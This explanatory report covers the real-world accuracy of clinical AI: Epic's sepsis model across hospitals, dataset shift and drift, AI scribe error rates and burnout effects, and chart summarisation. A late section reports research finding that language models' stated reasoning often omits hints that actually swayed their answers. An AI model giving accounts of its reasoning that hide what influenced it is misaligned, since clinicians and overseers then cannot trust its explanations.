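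Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single-centre study, doesn't fit that explanation. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors were also working both with and without it. Their detection rates without AI did not decline, and they improved among doctors who had started with high rates. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 doctors and was not randomised. Three years of extra practice could also have hidden a modest loss of skill.

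Colonoscopy software seems unlikely to cause a large and lasting loss of skill, though it could cause a temporary lapse of attention. These studies provide little evidence about tasks in which AI supplies the whole diagnosis, or about trainees who have never worked without it.

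## Why accuracy differs between hospitals and changes over time

A prediction model's test results become a poor guide to its accuracy when its patient population changes or when the same symptoms start to indicate something different. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

*Dataset shift* is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Let $X$ stand for what the model knows about a patient, such as age, pulse and blood tests, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each combination occurs, and it factors in two ways:

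$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose a hospital in a retirement town adopts a model developed at a university hospital with mostly young patients. The new hospital sees far more 85-year-olds, but an 85-year-old with a given pulse and blood count is equally likely to have the condition in both places. The model may still do badly because it learned from very few people of that age, so its estimates for them were poor even at the university hospital.

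In *label shift*, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Influenza looks much the same in January as in October, but many more of the people who arrive with a fever in January have it. A model fitted to October's patients will understate everyone's risk. If nothing else has changed, Bayes' theorem gives the exact correction. Where $\pi$ is the share of patients with the condition and $p$ is one patient's predicted risk,

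$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

If the share of patients with influenza rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of influenza rise by a factor of 2.25, and a patient whose risk the model estimates at 30% has an actual risk of about 49%.

In *concept drift*, $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of an outcome given a patient's data, changes. In the early 1990s, a very low count of CD4 immune cells meant that a patient with HIV would probably die within a few years. After combination drug treatment arrived in 1996, the same count meant a much lower risk of death, so a model trained on the earlier patients would have greatly overestimated that risk.

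A hospital can correct label shift with arithmetic. Correcting covariate shift may require more data on kinds of patient that were rare in the training data, and correcting concept drift requires new outcome data. Real changes usually combine these types, and some are hard to classify. For example, if a laboratory buys an analyser that reads 5% higher, recorded values rise even though the patients are the same. This looks like covariate shift but has the effect of concept drift, because a given recorded value now corresponds to a different risk.

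AUROC depends only on $P(X\mid Y)$, so pure label shift changes a model's PPV but not its AUROC. If a model's AUROC differs between two hospitals by more than chance, a difference in prevalence can't fully explain it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the Deterioration Index. It gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

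In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Michigan had set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred.

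These counts give a sepsis rate of 6.6%, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. For 1,000 hospitalisations, that works out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 alerts, 159 are false, and two thirds of the patients with sepsis get no alert. Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 14 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more alerts than the sepsis cases do.

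Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because staff had already acted. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all sepsis cases and about one in 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

### What counts as predicting sepsis

Epic's figure was much higher for two reasons, according to Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher on the Michigan study, in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's medical centre. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the ones that federal agencies apply, based on criteria such as abnormal vital signs and failing organs.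 Singh said the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

The choice of which scores to count can completely change how accurate a model appears. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the same model's accuracy three times across 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, counting a different set of its scores each time.

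| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one sign of suspicion (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The first version of the model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already suspected sepsis and ordered treatment. An evaluation that counts this score gives the model credit for the doctor's judgement, a problem researchers call *label leakage*.

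An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. It may slightly understate the model's accuracy, because a score calculated early in a stay uses fewer test results, and doctors sometimes order a blood culture as a precaution without expecting sepsis. Still, hospitals bought the model to start treatment sooner, and the last row of the table comes closest to measuring whether it could help them do that. Epic's figure was probably correct, but it measured something less useful.

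The definition of sepsis still affects the measured accuracy of Epic's second version, released in 2022. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system without alerting staff, and judged the same scores from 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions. Under the definition Medicare uses to rate hospitals' sepsis care, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures, so when a hospital compares two products by AUROC, the difference may come from the definitions used rather than the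 products.

### Nine hospitals with the same model

The same model, judged by the same method, does well in some hospitals and badly in others, which a difference in definitions can't explain. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the model's first version in nine networked US hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. They later gave each hospital's result to researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, who published them.

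| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The Epic sepsis model was barely better than chance in the two hospitals with the most sepsis and did best in the two with the least. Hospital H doesn't fit this pattern, so the sepsis rate explains only part of the difference in accuracy. According to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse in hospitals where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

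Pure label shift can't change AUROC, so the high sepsis rate at hospitals A and B is more likely a marker of something else. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. A fast pulse and low blood pressure stand out in someone who came in for a knee operation, but they are common on a cancer ward even in patients without sepsis. In the notation above, $P(X\mid Y=0)$ is different among very sick patients and overlaps more with $P(X\mid Y=1)$.

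This model worked worst at the hospitals with the most sepsis, which have the most to gain from an early warning.

### The Northwell meta-analysis and Epic's reply

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues at Northwell, 2026) pooled outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools. It found 22 studies of seven tools, five of which had been evaluated in more than one study.

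| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sepsis model | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Patient no-show | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The Deterioration Index performed about as well in outside evaluations as Epic had reported, so not every vendor figure is inflated. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, however, Epic's confidence intervals lie entirely above the pooled intervals from outside evaluations.

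The sepsis estimate of 0.65 is weaker evidence than "22 studies" suggests, because it comes from only three studies with 11 results. Nine of the results are for the hospitals in the table above. The other two are from the 2021 and 2024 Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods at the same medical centre and so must share many patients. The estimate therefore describes one hospital network and one university hospital.

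An average also isn't much use to a hospital when results vary this widely. Patel and colleagues report an $I^2$ of 99.7% for the sepsis model, which means that chance explains only 0.3% of the variation between results. They warn that alert thresholds don't transfer well either. At a threshold of 45, the End-of-Life Care Index had a sensitivity of 63% among people with metastatic cancer at one centre and 23% among adults aged 65 or over at another.

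Epic replied that the analysis was largely out of date. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. The spokesperson also said the central finding, that models benefit from local validation and customisation, matches Epic's advice to its customers.

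The reply describes the studies fairly, but it doesn't help hospitals that still run the first version of the model. By Epic's count, in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### The second version in four health systems

Epic's spokesperson pointed to a good evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It followed 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The model's second version replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. All four health systems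 first fine-tuned the model on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues then set a threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis rate in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
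| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. The second version also seems to rely much less on what clinicians have already done. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

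But the sites still differ a lot. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch well under 60% with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth's model has a higher AUROC than Oregon's, but a larger share of its alerts are false because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and its model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be about 50%.

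Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation. The model is probably better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than infections that begin in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases started in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Michigan and Oregon are also referral centres, whose patients stay longer and have more complicated illnesses. This matches the nine-hospital study, and Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

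Accuracy can also differ because hospitals draw and process blood at different speeds, which affects how many patients the model can cover even if the patients themselves are identical. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%, although clinicians would have had less than an hour to act on an alert.

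The number of alerts is still a burden, because staff would have to check 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The number falls to between 4 and 8 if sepsis at any point in the stay counts, which might be good enough for a watchlist but not for an urgent page. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

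Silencing can also hide correct alerts. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without fine-tuning it. They first used the usual method, one score per hospitalisation, and found an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. With eight-hour silencing, the AUROC was 0.53. Many patients who later developed sepsis had set off an early false alert, which then blocked alerts closer to the onset.

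The usual method overstates a model's accuracy because it scores patients with and without sepsis differently. For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay was under 5 hours, compared with nearly 7 days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alarm. The hourly method also has a weakness, because its result depends on the time windows the researchers choose. Dutta and colleagues also judged individual predictions over eight hours and got 0.84, but they used a locally trained model and combined the hours differently. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the local training.

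None of these studies measured whether patients did better, and a model's accuracy may not show how much it helps them. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on a model that was less accurate at two children's emergency departments than its vendor had reported. After the departments introduced it, together with a team huddle for each alert, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. They received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, a borderline result, and deaths fell from 6% to 4%, which could have been chance. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the model, the huddle or other changes during those years caused the improvements, but the results are a reason not to reject a tool on its accuracy alone.

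### A model that kept its accuracy

Some models stay accurate at other hospitals and in later years. Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, a recurrent neural network that processes a patient's measurements as a sequence over time, on data from its own patients from October 2014 to December 2015, and has used it since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, about as good as at Duke, although the state, type of hospital and years were all different and the test period included the COVID-19 pandemic.

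The same study reports a less impressive number, an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.177 to 0.252. The curve plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (another name for sensitivity) as the alert threshold falls. The area under it is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would give an area equal to the share of patients with the condition, which was 3.4% across Summa's departments. An area of 0.25 is about seven times that, but it still means that most alerts are false.

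AUROC can be high while PPV is low because AUROC takes into account the patients who correctly trigger no alert, and PPV does not. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports that a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases has a PPV of 24% at Summa's largest department. In 1,000 visits with 34 sepsis cases, that would mean about 20 correct alerts and 65 false ones. The false alerts affect less than 7% of the 966 patients without sepsis, so the model ranks patients well and AUROC is high. The other 901 correctly trigger no alert, but nurses see only the 85 alerts, about three quarters of which are false.

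One of the small standalone departments had the best AUROC of the four (0.960) and the worst AUPRC (0.177), most likely because sepsis was rarer there. At 60% sensitivity, only 16% of that department's alerts would be correct, but a hospital that knew only the AUROC would expect them to be the most trustworthy of the four.

The Summa result is good evidence that a sepsis model can stay accurate when it moves between hospitals, but the test was easier than those of Epic's model. It covered only emergency patients, for at most 36 hours, and used a different definition of sepsis. Epic's second version also does best in emergency departments. Some of the researchers belonged to the Duke team that developed Sepsis Watch. The study used old records, so nobody at Summa had to respond to the alerts. The AUROCs don't show that Duke's model is better than Epic's, because nobody has compared the two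 on the same patients.

### Changes over time

A model that a hospital has validated on its own patients can still work differently a few years later. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The first version of Epic's sepsis model produced 43% more alerts per day after those cases, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

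Nobody had altered the software, and several kinds of shift probably contributed. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, which is covariate shift. A new virus was also now often the cause of fever and rapid breathing, which changed how those signs related to the condition the model was built to find.

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to estimate which cancer patients are at high risk of dying within six months, so that their doctors can talk with them about the care they want. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm among Patients with Cancer during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the model became considerably worse at identifying high-risk patients and stayed worse. *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require a Lot of Expensive Humans* (KFF Health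 News, 2025) put the decline at 7 percentage points and reported that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt such a conversation.

Parikh and colleagues suspect that missing blood tests were part of the cause, because patients had fewer tests at the height of the pandemic. For example, a model that treats a missing test as normal will make a very sick patient look healthier. Neither overall discrimination nor calibration fell much. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but fewer of those who later died scored above the threshold that prompts a conversation. A hospital that tracked only AUROC could have missed the problem, but counting the patients flagged each week would have given some warning.

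An input can change noticeably without much effect on a model's predictions. At Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health fund, the values of one blood test shifted in 2023, but the predictions changed very little. The effect of a shift depends on how heavily the model relies on that input. Suppose a logistic model puts a patient's risk at 10%, and a laboratory change raises one test by half a unit. If the test has a weight of 0.1, the predicted risk rises to only 10.5%. If the weight is 1, it rises to 15.5%, which could push many patients over an alert threshold. Statistical tests can detect a shift in the inputs, but a hospital also has to check the predictions to find out whether the shift matters.

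Models don't necessarily get worse with age. Sepsis Watch worked well in 2020 and 2021, although Duke had trained it on data from patients seen in 2014 and 2015. Dutta and colleagues calculated their model's accuracy every week from March to August 2024 and found no drift, though less than six months is a short time to look for it. The decline at Pennsylvania and the surge in sepsis alerts both followed a sudden change in who came to hospital and what tests they had. This suggests that hospitals should recheck models after such changes as well as on a fixed schedule.

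## Why text-generating tools are harder to predict

A sepsis model returns the same score whenever it gets the same inputs, and the hospital can check that score against the patient's later diagnosis. An AI scribe can write two different notes from one recording, and both can be acceptable. The language model that writes the notes can also change without the hospital noticing. Most measurements of text-generating tools concern scribes.

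### Different notes from the same recording

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it gives a score $z_i$ to every piece that could come next, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws one at random:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ is a setting the developer chooses. Suppose a patient who is allergic to penicillin mumbles an answer about allergies, and at $T=1$ the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 90% and "none" 10%. About one draft in ten will say that the patient has no allergies. At $T=0.5$, about one in 80 will. A lower temperature makes the drafts more alike but not necessarily more accurate. If "none" had been the more probable answer, nearly every draft would be wrong at a low temperature. A hospital that tests a scribe only once on each recording can't tell how much the notes vary from one run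 to the next.

It's also hard to say what the right note would have been. The usual method is to compare the draft with a clinician's own note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Some of these were probably deliberate, since a good note leaves things out, but a scribe that recorded the consultation perfectly would still be marked down when compared with these notes.

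The output also depends on the instructions and on the template that sets the note's headings. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, the same instructions gave different results in different language models, so a hospital may need to rewrite its instructions when it changes models.

Changing a scribe's template doesn't always change its error rate much. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, testing one of them with two templates, which produced 0.45 and 0.46 errors per note.

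Model changes are hard to detect from outside. The weights of a risk score usually stay fixed until the vendor releases a new version. But the company that supplies a scribe's language model can update or retire it, and the scribe's developer then has to adapt. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, warn that these models are updated often and without notice, which limits how long any test result holds. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they audited, so they could only date their results. Updates can also improve a tool. A 24-week trial at UW Health in Wisconsin found no drift in its scribe's performance, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

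### From the recording to the signed note

An AI scribe that relies on a microphone can't record what the clinician sees but nobody mentions. Adding a camera may help. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with video documented simulated medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Only 10 of those errors were omissions, but one of the others recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

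Speech recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript and labels who is speaking. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the scribe at a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Clinicians are likely to notice that error, but a plausible wrong drug is more dangerous. For example, one of the scribes in the Fox audit replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

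Interpreters add another source of error. Rabotin and colleagues scripted five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. The two AI scribes received audio in both languages, but one carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through most often (8 of 10 with one scribe and all 10 with the other). In one case, the patient said he didn't hear well, the interpreter left it out, and one scribe wrote that he had "no other hearing problems". The researchers didn't have the transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether the speech recognition had failed on the Spanish or the language model had discarded it.

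The language model then turns the transcript into a note. It can omit important details when selecting what to include, and it is more likely to invent details because it has to fit informal speech under formal headings. Two of the three audited scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, in which no examination could have happened. This is probably because clinical notes usually have an examination section, so the model produces text to fill it. The table gives other examples from the audit.

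| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Staff still have to arrange an ECG | ECG performed in clinic today |
| The clinician suggests a thumb splint, then changes it to a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |
| The clinician says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | Advice to the patient, but no diagnosis |
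| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | Allergic to aspirin |

The last patient had chest pain, so the invented allergy could have led staff to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Finally, the clinician reviews the draft and signs it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reported that physicians at UC Davis Health in California changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (15%) unedited. The unedited notes may have been correct as drafted. But automation bias makes review an unreliable safeguard. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

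An error missed in review can affect later work. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University points out in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that other staff use the finished notes to prepare insurance claims, reconcile medications and plan later visits. They weren't in the room, so they are less likely to notice a mistake than the clinician who signed the note.

### How often drafts contain errors

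The UC Davis study is the more realistic of two recent attempts to measure this. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for a pilot used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if not corrected). One error, an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that the physician had not given, was rated 4.

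| Problem in the draft | Share of 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| Any error rated 4 or 5 | 5.3% |

Physicians graded their own visits from memory, so they may have missed things. They were also early adopters, and most graded fewer notes than the hospital had asked for.

The Fox audit was more systematic but used no live patients. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. The scribes had no patient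 records, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, the figure is 24.8%.

Clinicians checked samples of the results. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. They also judged that all 13 errors in their samples that the models had rejected were real. Either the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to accept whatever errors they are shown, and the samples are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

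Measured error rates depend heavily on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same notes with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they re-examined had an error. A vendor's claim that "6% of notes contain errors" therefore means little without the instructions its reviewers followed. Where the two studies measured something similar, their results were close. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, compared with the 18% at UC Davis.

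Neither figure shows that AI scribes are worse than doctors at writing notes. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In another study they describe, eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers wrote notes on five standard cases, and thirty blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality. Both studies favour human notes, but the human error rate is far from zero, and a tired doctor at the end of a clinic may do worse than a note-taker in a study.

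### Time saved and burnout

Early studies suggested that AI scribes save a great deal of time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation time by 69% in simulated consultations, although the visits were not significantly shorter. Trials in real clinics have found much smaller time savings.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomised 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual methods for two months. Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with usual care, while DAX had no significant effect. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group. The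 23-second difference adds up to about eight minutes over 20 visits. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit could be larger.

The UW Health trial found a larger saving. It gave 66 practitioners a scribe at different, randomly chosen times, and they spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes. The vendor didn't fund the trial, according to the disclosures in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). A comparison of 1,809 clinicians who had scribes with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic centres, found a saving between the two, at 16 minutes of documentation in an eight-hour day, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Most of the clinicians with scribes had chosen to have one, which makes the comparison weaker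 than a randomised one.

Scribes seem to help more with exhaustion than with time. At UW Health, scores for work exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and both scribes at UCLA were associated with modest improvements in burnout scores. Rebecca Mishuris, a researcher on the five-centre study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved was unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. Writing notes from memory may be more tiring than the time it takes would suggest. But clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and enthusiasm for a new tool can affect survey answers.

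The largest reported drop in burnout is also the least reliable figure. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it compared the same people before and after, and employees of Abridge, which sells scribes, co-wrote the paper. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the evidence on documentation time as low certainty, and the confidence interval for time saved included zero.

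The benefit is real but not large when weighed against the error rates. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, a physician with 20 visits a day has to catch about one a day, and careful reading uses up some of the minutes saved. The UCLA trial recorded one mild adverse event, but a two-month trial is too small to measure rare serious harm. A hospital could reasonably adopt a scribe to make its doctors' work less exhausting, but the case for using one to fit in more patients is weaker because the extra visits would take up the time needed for checking.

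### Summaries and questions about the record

Other tools start from the patient's record instead of a recording. Some summarise a hospital stay or a long history, and others answer a clinician's questions about the chart. The record may contain outdated medication lists, contradictory notes and errors that staff have copied forward for years, and the tools may repeat any of them.

*Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays written by physicians and by a large language model. Reviewers, who did not know the source of each summary, rated the overall quality as similar but found an average of 2.9 errors per summary in the model's summaries and 1.8 in the physicians'. The potential for harm was low for both, though higher for the model's.

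Checking the statements in a summary is becoming easier. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark by Chung and colleagues (2026) in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. That figure doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong, and it doesn't cover facts they left out. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, gives a missed allergy as an example of an omission that could harm a patient.

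When a text-generating tool answers a question about a patient's chart, the answer may not show that the tool missed a record. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted to contrast dye, and the only mention is in a scanned letter from 2019. If the tool's search misses the letter, it may answer "no", just as it would if it had searched the whole chart and found no reaction. Tests before release also can't cover every question. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that users change what they ask as they gain experience with a tool, so its accuracy can change even if the model and the patients stay the same.

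### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

A clinician who doubts a model's answer can ask for an explanation and will usually get a fluent one. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by producing likely text, so the stated reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now out of date, and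 the questions weren't clinical, but a hospital has no general way to tell whether a newer model's stated reasons are more faithful.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the reasons behind it are correct either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians and a language model judged whether AI answers to patients' questions were complete. When both judged an answer incomplete, they rarely named the same omission.

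### Language models as judges

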